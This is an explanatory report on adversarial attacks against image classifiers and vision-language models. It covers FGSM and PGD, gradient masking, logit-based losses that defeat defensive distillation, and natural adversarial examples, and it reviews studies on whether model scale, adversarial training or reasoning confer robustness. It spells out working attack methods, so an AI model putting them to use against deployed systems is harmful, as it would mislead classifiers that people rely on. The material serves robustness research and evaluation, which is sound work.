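# Standard adversarial attacks on complex classifiers, and the case for natural adversarial examples

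## What are standard attacks and natural adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input that a classifier gets wrong but a person still classifies correctly. In the best-known kind, an attacker alters an ordinary photograph by adding a pattern too faint for the eye to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a network that had recognised a panda classifies the altered photograph as a gibbon with high confidence. The problem is older than deep learning; researchers were fooling linear spam filters in 2004.

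The usual way to find such a pattern is to follow the classifier's gradient. In this report, a standard attack is any method that does this while keeping the pattern within a small, fixed size limit. Classifiers can also misclassify unaltered photographs, which researchers call natural adversarial examples. Some researchers argue that standard attacks, first built for small networks, work less well on large modern ones, and that natural examples are a better test. This argument combines several claims that could be true or false separately. Distinguishing them requires some vocabulary, starting with what a classifier computes.

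### From pixels to a gradient

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels reaches the classifier as a list of 150,528 numbers, three per pixel, each usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Call the list $x$. The network turns it into one raw score per class, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. These scores are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the answer. A formula called softmax converts them into probabilities:

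$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training also needs a number for how wrong the network is on an image whose true class is $y$. This is the loss, and the common choice is cross-entropy:

$$L(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The loss is close to zero when the network gives the true class a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. In training, the computer works out how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and works out how the loss changes with each pixel value. The result is the gradient with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x L$, which contains 150,528 numbers, one for each entry of $x$. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, can also compute this gradient with little computation.

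Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out:

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

A step in this direction lowers the true class's logit and raises those of the other classes, with the largest increases for the most likely ones. If the network is almost certain of the true class, $p_y - 1$ and all the other $p_i$ are close to zero, so the whole gradient nearly vanishes.

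### One step, or many

The perturbation budget ε limits how much the attacker may change the input. Most work on images applies this limit to each input value separately. With ε = 8/255, each value may change by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files. In Croce and Hein's definition, the attack starts from an image that the classifier gets right, and it succeeds if the classifier gives a different answer for some image within the budget.

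The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, spends the whole budget in one move:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y))$$

The sign function throws away the size of each gradient entry and keeps only its direction. Every value goes up by ε or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. (Values that would leave the valid range stop at its edge.)

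Why should such a small change do any harm? Goodfellow and colleagues answer with the simplest model there is, a linear score $w^\top x$, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose the attacker wants the score to fall. Every input with a positive weight goes down by ε and every input with a negative weight goes up by ε, so every product moves the score the same way. With $n$ inputs and a mean weight size of $m$, the total shift is $\varepsilon m n$. Take the 150,528 inputs of our photograph and a mean weight size of just 0.001:

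$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 4.7$$

No pixel has visibly changed, but the score has fallen from 3 to −1.7. If the score is the log-odds of a two-class classifier, confidence in the right class has dropped from 95% to about 15%. Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, the typical shift from noise is about 0.012, nearly 400 times smaller than the shift from the attack. The attack works because many tiny changes all push the score in the same direction, so its effect grows with the number of inputs. On a 28 × 28 grey image with weights of the same size, the attack would shift the score by only 0.025.

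Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough, since designers choose components that behave almost linearly to make training easier. Their results are consistent with this. They tested FGSM on MNIST handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25. This is large, but people can still read the digits because the images are nearly pure black and white. The attack drove a shallow softmax classifier to 99.9% error and a multi-layer "maxout" network to 89.4%. The deeper network did slightly better, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was higher, at 97.6% against 79.3%.

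For a linear model FGSM finds the worst change exactly. For a deep network it is a guess, because the gradient at the original image may no longer point the right way a short distance off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

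$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\right)$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which clips any value outside the budget to the nearest edge of it. If a pixel value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and a step moves it to 110, the projection sets it to 108. FGSM is the special case of a single step of size ε.

PGD often starts from a random point inside the budget, since a different start may lead to a different adversarial example. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of images. The attacks ended at many different points, but with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find examples with much higher loss than PGD does. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack after seeing PGD fail on some models. It combines several attacks and has no settings for the user to tune.

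### What the attacker can see, and how to count a success

Both formulas use the gradient, which an attacker needs the model's weights to compute. An attack by someone who can read the weights is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or not even those. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls black-box attacks the most practical because they use only the interfaces that any customer has. It recommends studying white-box attacks mainly because they test a system against the worst case.

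An attacker without the model's weights can either query the model many times and learn from its outputs, or run a white-box attack on their own network, called the surrogate, and use the result against the target. The second method, called transfer, often works even when the two networks have different designs and training data.

Papers report the outcome of an attack in two ways. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its aim, but papers differ on which inputs they count. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and an attack then flips 60 of those 80. Robust accuracy is 20%. The success rate is 75% if we count only the images the model had right before the attack, and 80% if we count all 100 and treat the 20 it already had wrong as successes.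 Both numbers depend on the attack as well as the model, so a weak attack will make any model look robust.

### Mistakes without added noise

Random pixel values produce static, and images that could have come from a camera occupy only a thin region of the space of possible inputs, called the data manifold. One common explanation of standard attacks is that they push an image slightly off this manifold, into a region the classifier's training data didn't cover. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) argue in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* that a deployed classifier is unlikely to encounter such images, so they give little insight into how it will behave.

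A natural adversarial example is a realistic, noise-free input that the classifier gets wrong. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, put the difference in terms of sets. Let $f$ be the classifier, $O$ a perfect human judge and $N$ the set of natural images. Then:

$$\text{natural} = \{x \in N : f(x) \neq O(x)\}$$

$$\text{constrained} = \{x + \delta : x \in N,\ \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon,\ f(x+\delta) \neq O(x+\delta)\}$$

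They call the examples that standard attacks produce "constrained". By these definitions, every natural example is also a constrained one, with a perturbation δ of zero. This is a little misleading in practice, because a standard attack normally starts from an image that the classifier gets right, while a natural example is by definition one that it gets wrong.

By this definition, a natural adversarial example is a test error, as Collins and colleagues point out. It is adversarial because someone set out to find or create it.

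Natural adversarial examples can be collected by searching for them. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) gathered real photographs and kept those that a chosen network misclassified. This procedure, called adversarial filtration, produced the ImageNet-A test set. One of the photographs shows a candle with no pumpkin or carved face, yet the network labels it "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% confidence.

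Generated examples are natural adversarial examples that researchers create. Zhao and colleagues trained a generative model on handwritten digits and searched it for variants of a given digit that change a classifier's answer. In one variant, the vertical stroke of a 5 is fainter, as if the pen were running dry, and LeNet, an early convolutional network, classifies it as a 3. Later work uses diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step, or image editors that follow written instructions. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) use such an editor to change the background, weather or surface material in a photograph until the classifier fails.

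A generated image may no longer show the object it is supposed to show. For example, if a generator thins a church until it really does look like a tower, a classifier that labels it "tower" has not made a mistake. Collected photographs mostly avoid this problem because the person choosing them can check what they show.

Collins and colleagues attribute such errors to shortcuts. A network that has learned to recognise sharks partly by the sea around them may not recognise one lying on sand. If many networks learn the same shortcut from similar data, they can all misclassify the same picture.

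### Four claims in one argument

The claim "standard attacks are weak on complex classifiers" can mean at least three things. The word "complex" is also ambiguous, since it may refer to more parameters, more layers, more training data or higher accuracy, which need not occur together.

It may mean that large models are harder to fool even for an attacker with full access. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) takes it as an observed fact that complex networks are more robust than simple ones, even with ordinary training. It argues that a richer family of functions lets training get closer to the best possible classifier, and that, under a condition on the margin between classes, the best classifier on clean data is also the best one under attack. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar on a very small scale. Fooling LeNet, which had 98.7% test accuracy, took larger changes to the digits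 than fooling a random forest of five decision trees with 90.5%. Mądry and colleagues also found that capacity matters, but much of their case concerns adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacks made against it. They found that a network needs far more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. This finding concerns what a large network can learn from adversarial training, and it doesn't show that size alone protects a network. The linear argument gives no reason to expect such protection either, since nothing in $\varepsilon m n$ shrinks when a network gets more layers. Settling the question would take strong white-box attacks, with the same budget, on networks that differ in little but size.

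It may instead mean that attacks fail for technical reasons, missing adversarial examples that exist within the budget. Researchers call it gradient masking when adversarial examples exist nearby but the gradient is useless to the attacker. The vanishing gradient described earlier is one cause. Multiplying all the logits of a network by a large constant changes none of its answers but moves its probabilities towards 0 and 1, and the computer may then round the gradient to exactly zero, leaving PGD with nothing to follow. Croce and Hein attribute some overestimates of robustness to this weakness of cross-entropy, together with PGD's fixed step size. In principle, a simple way to check is to run a different attack on the same model, which was not robust if that attack succeeds.

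It may instead mean that attacks made on one model fail on another because the attacker does not know enough about the target. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour images, the best network from Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against black-box and transfer attacks. Stronger attacks do not always transfer better. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports an early finding that iterated attacks transferred less well than plain FGSM. According to work that NIST cites, the surrogate's complexity also affects how well attacks transfer, so "complex" can describe either the surrogate or the target.

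A recent comparison shows how easy it is to confuse these meanings. Song and colleagues limited four earlier black-box attacks to 100 queries per image. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on ResNet-50, a convolutional network from 2015, and on three newer designs.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin | DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFlow | 18.6% | 5.8% | 4.1% | 5.9% |
| DIFAttack | 46.7% | 17.2% | 23.9% | 25.4% |
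| CGAttack | 44.0% | 22.2% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| MCGAttack | 82.6% | 49.4% | 23.8% | 26.6% |

All four attacks do much worse on the newer networks, but this doesn't establish that modern classifiers are robust. Three of the attacks rely on what they learned from surrogate models, so a poor match between surrogate and target could explain part of their drop in success. It can't explain AdvFlow's drop, because AdvFlow starts from a generative model of images and uses no surrogate classifier. The newer networks may be harder to fool, or 100 queries may be too few; NIST reports that recent query attacks usually need up to 1,000. None of the attacks had access to the networks' weights, so the table doesn't show how well a white-box attack would do.

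Whether natural adversarial examples do better than standard attacks depends on the measure. Collins and colleagues report that their generated images have comparable success in the white-box setting and transfer much better to other networks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that natural examples are a realistic threat, because attackers can often submit any picture they like and so can copy a known error without using gradients. Both claims could be true even if PGD fooled every large classifier.

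Comparing error rates between standard attacks and natural examples also takes care. PGD starts from images that the network classifies correctly and tries to alter each one so that the network misclassifies it. A collected test set of natural examples contains only images that some network has already misclassified, so that network's error rate on the set is 100% by construction, and only other networks' error rates are informative. A fair comparison would use the same target network, give both attackers the same access to it, and have people confirm that each image's label is still correct.

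## Are larger classifiers harder to attack?

The fairest test is to build one network at several sizes and attack each version with the same budget. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) did this in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* with Inception v3, a convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Kurakin and colleagues multiplied the number of filters in every layer by a factor between 0.5 and 2. Each filter has weights for every filter in the layer before it, so doubling the factor roughly quadruples the number of parameters. The largest network therefore had about sixteen times as many parameters as the smallest.

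The researchers trained two networks at each size, one in the ordinary way and one adversarially. Larger networks also classified more clean photographs correctly, which would raise their accuracy under attack even if they were no harder to fool. To correct for this, the researchers divided each network's accuracy under attack by its accuracy on clean photographs. A network that gets 80% of clean photographs right and 40% of attacked ones scores 0.5. A score of 1 means the attack does not lower accuracy.

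With ordinary training, the score peaked at a middle network size. Kurakin and colleagues suspected that the largest networks had begun to overfit. With adversarial training, the score against attacks that take a single gradient step kept rising with size, and came close to 1 at twice the normal width. Against attacks that take many steps, the score usually rose with size but never came close to 1.

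The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because its adversarial training used only single-step attacks. This training gave little protection against many-step attacks, as another comparison using normal-sized networks shows. The attack pushed each image towards the class with the lowest probability, within a budget of 8/255. Adversarial training raised accuracy from 27.2% to 74.5% against one step of this attack, but only from 1.8% to 3.0% against many steps. Much of the robustness gained with size was therefore resistance to a weak attack. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on many-step attacks, gained nothing from it, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

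### Large networks with ordinary training

Researchers have since built much larger networks, and by one measure these are clearly harder to fool. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models, from networks with about 20 million parameters to one with nearly 3 billion. They averaged the attack success rate over six kinds of attack and fitted a line:

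$$\text{attack success (\%)} = 141.18 - 13.39 \, \log_{10}(\text{parameters})$$

Multiplying the number of parameters by ten adds 1 to the logarithm, so it lowers attack success by 13.4 percentage points. Doubling the parameters buys about 4 points. The line gives 42% for ResNet-50, with its 25.6 million parameters, and 21% for a network with a billion. (It would reach zero at about 35 billion, so it presumably flattens somewhere before that.)

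Individual networks can be far from the line. For SwinV2-L, which has 198 million parameters, the line predicts a rate of 30%, but the measured rate was 16.8%. That gap is about as large as the gain from making a network ten times larger. The best result, 10.3%, came from the largest version of DINOv2, a family of networks that Meta trained without labels on 142 million carefully selected images. Two networks trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did no better.

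Unlike PGD, the attacks in this study use no gradients and have no limit on the size of the change. Some shift a photograph's hue, saturation, contrast or brightness by a random amount. Others overlay a half-transparent geometric pattern, manipulate objects in the scene, add common corruptions or replace the photograph with an artistic rendition.

Resistance to random changes implies very little about resistance to changes chosen by an attacker. In the linear example, the gradient attack moved the score nearly 400 times as far as random noise did. A network could become much more robust to noise and still have no defence against PGD. Zimmerli and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their trend holds for gradient attacks.

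*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) answers this question for DINOv2. It attacked three versions of the network, with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters. The attacker had full access to the weights, a budget of 3/255 and 50 gradient steps. The task was image retrieval, in which the network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and a search returns the stored photographs with the most similar features. The attacker altered the query photograph so that its features pointed as far as possible away from the original ones. Retrieval was scored by mean average precision, which is 100% if every matching photograph ranks above every non-matching one.

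The three versions of DINOv2 scored 84.5%, 88.2% and 88.9% without an attack, and all three scored 0.46% under PGD. Belousov and colleagues also tried two variants of PGD, one with momentum and one called SIA, which averages the gradient over randomly transformed copies of the image. No version of DINOv2 scored above 1.6% under any of the three attacks.

The 300-million-parameter version is the large DINOv2 that came a close second among the 36 models in the study by Zimmerli and colleagues. The same backbone can thus rank near the top on masks and corruptions and fail completely against an attacker who has access to its gradient. Retrieval is a different task from classification, but that difference does little to support the view that larger models are harder to attack. When Belousov and colleagues attacked a classifier built on the smallest version, PGD cut its accuracy from 94.9% to zero.

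All the scores under attack are so close to zero that the experiment could not reveal a small advantage for the larger networks. For example, an attack might need a budget of 1/255 to fool the largest network but only half that to fool the smallest. Testing this would require attacks with a series of smaller budgets. But at 3/255, a change that people can hardly see, a fourteenfold increase in parameters gave no practical protection.

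Size did help once Belousov and colleagues added a defence. Dithering reduces each colour channel to a few levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, which breaks up the attacker's pattern. With three levels per channel, the scores under SIA recovered to 72%, 83% and 89% from the smallest version to the largest, which almost regained its clean score. Larger networks seem to better tolerate the damage dithering does to the picture. However, the attackers in this comparison did not know about the dithering. An attacker who allowed for it lowered the smallest version's score from 72.0% to 67.6%.

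### A proof for untrained networks

Why would a bigger network be just as easy to fool? Part of an answer comes from Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, who prove that convolutional networks are typically vulnerable before any training has taken place. They consider a network with random weights that sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its output. For a given input $x$, a single gradient step flips the sign with a probability of at least 95%. The step is also very short. If most of the input values are well away from zero, its length is of the order of

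$$\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $\|x\|$ is the length of the input as a vector and $d$ is the number of input values. For a photograph with 150,528 values, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so the step is roughly a quarter of one per cent of the photograph's own length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network's design. No method could do much better, since even a random linear classifier requires a step of this order.

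The core of the proof is short. Daniely and Mehalel show that three things hold with high probability:

1. The output is small, with a size of at most $a$.
2. The gradient at $x$ has a length of at least $C$.
3. Within a distance of $2a/C$ from $x$, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$.

The second and third facts together mean that the gradient has a length of at least $2C/3$ everywhere in that neighbourhood. An attacker who follows it for a distance of $2a/C$ therefore changes the output by at least

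$$\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$$

This is more than $a$, so the sign flips. The argument applies to a path that follows the gradient continuously, and the proof for a single step is more technical. The third fact is a precise version of Goodfellow and colleagues' assumption that deep networks are nearly linear, and Daniely and Mehalel show that it becomes more accurate as the images get larger.

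The theorem requires constant depth, layers that don't widen too much from one to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the widely used ReLU. Most importantly, it applies to networks with random weights, and training could in principle remove the weakness. So the theorem doesn't explain what happened to DINOv2, which is a trained network of a different type. But it is evidence against the idea that vulnerability comes only from overfitting or poor data, since these networks are vulnerable before they have seen any data.

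### What adversarial training changes

Ordinary training does little to remove it, because it lowers the loss only at the training images themselves. Adversarial training has a different objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \right]$$

The inner part finds the change $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss the most, in practice with a few steps of PGD. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower that loss.

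This demands far more of the network. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. With a budget of 8/255, each value can take up to 17 levels, so each training image has up to $17^{3072}$ possible versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits. The network has to classify all of them correctly, and extra parameters help it learn the more intricate boundary between classes that this requires. In ordinary training, the loss doesn't reward correct answers on the altered versions, so the extra parameters go towards accuracy on unaltered images.

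In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) provide comparisons between classifiers of different sizes with the same defence. They attacked adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 4/255. The three ResNets in the table had basic adversarial training, and the other four had an improved recipe with pretraining and heavy data augmentation. AutoAttack has full access to the network. Square is a black-box attack that queries the target and uses no surrogate, while LGV is a transfer attack.

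| Network | Parameters | AutoAttack success | Square success | LGV success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 50.53% | 20.58% | 2.27% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 43.84% | 16.05% | 2.92% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 68.9 million | 42.87% | 15.09% | 2.58% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.6 million | 28.01% | 8.90% | 0.92% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 25.95% | 8.56% | 1.07% |
| Swin-B | 87.8 million | 27.14% | 8.71% | 0.91% |
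| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 25.98% | 8.65% | 1.03% |

Within each family, AutoAttack succeeds less often against the larger network, but the drop is modest and shrinks as the networks grow. Going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 lowers its success rate by 6.7 points, and moving from ResNet-50 to a network with 2.7 times as many parameters lowers it by only one more point. More than doubling the network's size lowers it by 2.1 points for ConvNeXt and 1.2 for Swin.

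Success rates vary much less with classifier size under the black-box attacks. Square's success rate falls by about 5 points from the smallest to the largest ResNet but hardly falls between the smaller and larger versions of ConvNeXt and Swin. LGV's success rates show no trend with size, and they are already so low that they have little room to fall.

The training recipe and the architecture make more difference than size. Swin-B has only about 1.3 times as many parameters as WideResNet-50-2, yet AutoAttack's success on it is nearly 16 points lower. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that even minor changes can matter a great deal. Most notably, they replaced the first stage of a vision transformer, which normally cuts the image into square patches, with a few convolutional layers. Djilani and colleagues include a small transformer with such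 a first stage. It has 22.8 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 48.1%, compared with 38.1% for the WideResNet, which is three times its size.

Adversarial training also has a large effect when model size stays the same. Djilani and colleagues ran 13 black-box attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and on an adversarially trained one. The best attack succeeded on about 90% of images against the ordinary network, but none reached 17% against the adversarially trained one.

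### How far scaling can go

If size helps adversarially trained networks a little, perhaps enough of it would solve the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to estimate how much would be enough. They trained convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using between 5 and 100 million artificial images from generative models, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For training images of perfect quality, it is

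$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. The last term, $E$, remains however large both become.

Enlarging a network is therefore an inefficient use of computing power if the data do not grow with it. With good artificial images, the best use of additional computing power is to increase both at about the same rate. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training set. With the same amount of computation, they trained a smaller network, with 79 million parameters, on more images. It reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, beating the record by about one percentage point.

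With a larger computing budget they reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record for CIFAR-10 in 2024, but still 20 points below the network's clean accuracy of 93.68%. According to their formula, further scaling would bring slow gains and then a plateau near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. Their own best networks took more than $10^{21}$, so the estimate extends the curve by up to a factor of a billion. The exact number is therefore unreliable, but scaling alone would be impractical even if the estimate were off by a large factor.

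The plateau may exist because some attacks change an image so much that it no longer clearly shows its original class. Three members of Bartoldson's team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked images that the team's best network got wrong, and judged 727 of them invalid for this reason. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human testers made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else. If people would have classified all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy under this attack would be about 90%, close to the predicted plateau.

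The human benchmark relies on only three testers, all from the research team, and the agreement between the two figures may be partly luck. The invalid images are harder to dismiss, because the correct class is no longer recognizable to a person, as it must be in an adversarial example. An attacker has to change more of what the picture shows to fool a more robust network, so some of the attacker's successes are no longer mistakes by the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, so the test accounts for some of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10, though most of the gap is real.

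In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained much larger networks on ImageNet. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because each step includes an attack, so they did most of it on small images. Their networks saw 5.12 billion samples at 84 × 84 pixels and less than 1% of that number at higher resolutions. The largest network, a vision transformer called ViT-g with about a billion parameters, reached a robust accuracy of 71.0% under AutoAttack and a clean accuracy of 83.9%. They reported a gain of 11.4 points over the previous record.

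Little of that gain seems to come from the last increase in size. In the results that Wang and colleagues published with their code, a ViT-H with roughly 630 million parameters, trained on the same schedule, reached 69.8% and matched the larger model's clean accuracy. Increasing the size to a billion parameters therefore added 1.2 points. The earlier record holders were smaller, but they were also trained on far fewer images, so the remaining 10 points can't be attributed to size alone.

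### More computation for each answer

A model can also use more computation after training, for example by writing out a chain of reasoning before it answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this protects vision-language models, which take a picture and a written question and reply in text. The test used 200 photographs that other researchers had attacked on a set of surrogate models, with a budget of 16/255. Each model had to choose the right class from a list, once directly and once after reasoning.

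| Model | Adversarial training | Attacked, direct answer | Attacked, after reasoning | Gain from reasoning on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | none | 38.0% | 44.5% | 12.5 points |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | light | 56.0% | 65.5% | 9.5 points |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | extensive | 62.0% | 73.0% | 10.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | none | 27.0% | 27.5% | 5.0 points |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | none | 13.0% | 18.0% | 10.5 points |

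The two large models, with 90 and 72 billion parameters, chose from 1,000 classes while the others chose from 30, so their accuracies are not comparable. The gains from reasoning are more informative. In the two adversarially trained models, reasoning helped as much on attacked photographs as on clean ones. In the other three, the gain on attacked photographs was about half the gain on clean ones or less.

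McDonald and colleagues count only the gains of the adversarially trained models as statistically significant. But they used a strict threshold and only 200 photographs, and the gains of LLaVA and Qwen would both have passed the more usual threshold of 5%. It is safer to conclude that reasoning helps less without adversarial training, rather than not at all.

White-box attacks showed a similar pattern. In one test, PGD altered a photograph of a football until the model described its shape as "cube". The prompt contained a correct description of the ball and an instruction to trust the text if it conflicted with the picture. Repeating the description made the model process more text, a crude way of adding computation. Across twelve such tests, with a very large perturbation budget of 64/255, five repetitions raised the average number of steps PGD needed from 25 to 63 against the extensively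 trained model, and from 6.2 to 7.4 against ordinary LLaVA. Even the larger increase only delays the attacker, who can often succeed by taking more steps.

The difference probably arises because the model reasons from the features its image encoder produces. If the attack has already corrupted those features, more reasoning still works from false information. For example, one of the 200 attacked photographs shows a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. After light adversarial training of its image encoder, InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters, mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. Without that training, it wrote that the snout was absent and then gave the wrong answer.

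### Which kind of complexity helps?

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* argues that complexity helps even with ordinary training. If "complex" means more parameters, this seems to hold for masks, colour shifts and corruptions, though the networks compared are so different that the evidence is limited. The DINOv2 results contradict it for white-box gradient attacks. The largest version was the most accurate on clean images but failed just as badly as the others, which also weakens the case that higher accuracy protects a classifier. Kurakin and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2016, when their widest ordinary networks had the best clean accuracy but not the best score under attack.

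The evidence on depth is weaker. When Kurakin and colleagues added two blocks of layers to Inception v3, its accuracy under a single-step attack at 8/255 rose from 27.2% to 30.0% with ordinary training and from 74.5% to 75.6% with adversarial training. The extra blocks changed more than the network's depth, and a single-step attack is a weak test of robustness.

More training data by itself does little to lower attack success. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted data and parameters together, ten times as many images lowered attack success by only half a point, while ten times as many parameters lowered it by 12.5 points. In adversarial training, however, Bartoldson and colleagues found that data matter about as much as parameters.

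Greater complexity makes a classifier harder to attack with gradients mainly when the classifier is adversarially trained, and even then the gains are small and take a lot of compute. Most large classifiers have had no such training. If PGD fails on one of them, a fault in the attack is a more likely explanation than the number of parameters.

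## When does an attack fail although adversarial examples exist?

Each PGD step relies on the gradient at the current image. The attack can fail because the computed gradient is zero or points the wrong way, or because the gradient is correct but the steps are too few or badly sized. The adversarial examples still exist in all of these cases, and each fault has its own remedy.

### Saturation and rounding

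Take a classifier with two classes, and let Δ be the logit gap, meaning the true class's logit minus the other one's. Softmax gives the other class a probability of $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$, so the cross-entropy gradient becomes

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}\,(\nabla_x z_{\text{other}} - \nabla_x z_y)$$

The bracketed term is the direction the attacker wants, and the fraction only scales it. The fraction is about 0.007 when the gap is 5 and about $10^{-13}$ when the gap is 30.

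A tiny factor harms the attack only through rounding, because PGD uses just the sign of each gradient entry. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so with a logit gap of 30 the computer stores $p_y$ as exactly 1. (A gap of about 17 is enough, or about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic.) The term $p_y - 1$ is then zero, and the attack loses the half of the gradient that lowers the true class's logit. The other half remains until the other class's probability also rounds to zero, at a gap of roughly 100. Beyond that gap, every entry of the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started.

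A defence called defensive distillation owed its early success to this effect. It trains a network with the logits divided by a constant, the temperature, and drops the division when the network is put to use. The network learns larger logits to compensate. At a temperature of 100, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, against 5.8 without distillation. The defence had cut the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Yet in a short note from the same year, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), an old attack succeeded on 96.4% of images once the two researchers had shrunk the inputs to the softmax and made two other minor changes. (FGSM still failed after such a correction, and they could not explain why.)

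A cleaner remedy leaves the softmax out of the attack. Carlini and Wagner used a loss on the difference between logits:

$$L_{\text{CW}} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

Its gradient has no probability in front that could vanish, and the loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Attacks built on logit differences succeeded on every image against the distilled networks. The size of this loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein divide it by another difference. In their difference of logits ratio (DLR), $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits:

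$$L_{\text{DLR}} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Multiplying every logit by 100 does not change the DLR loss. One CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.3% kept 79.7% accuracy under a variant of PGD with cross-entropy loss, but 41.2% when the attack used a DLR loss aimed at particular wrong classes.

An attack can also keep cross-entropy and rescale the logits. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds on a loss that divides all logits by the gap between the top two. The rescaled gap is always 1, so in the two-class example the factor is always $1/(1+e)$, or about 0.27. The paper's refinement chooses the scale that minimises the worst-case rounding error. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy or either of the logit losses.

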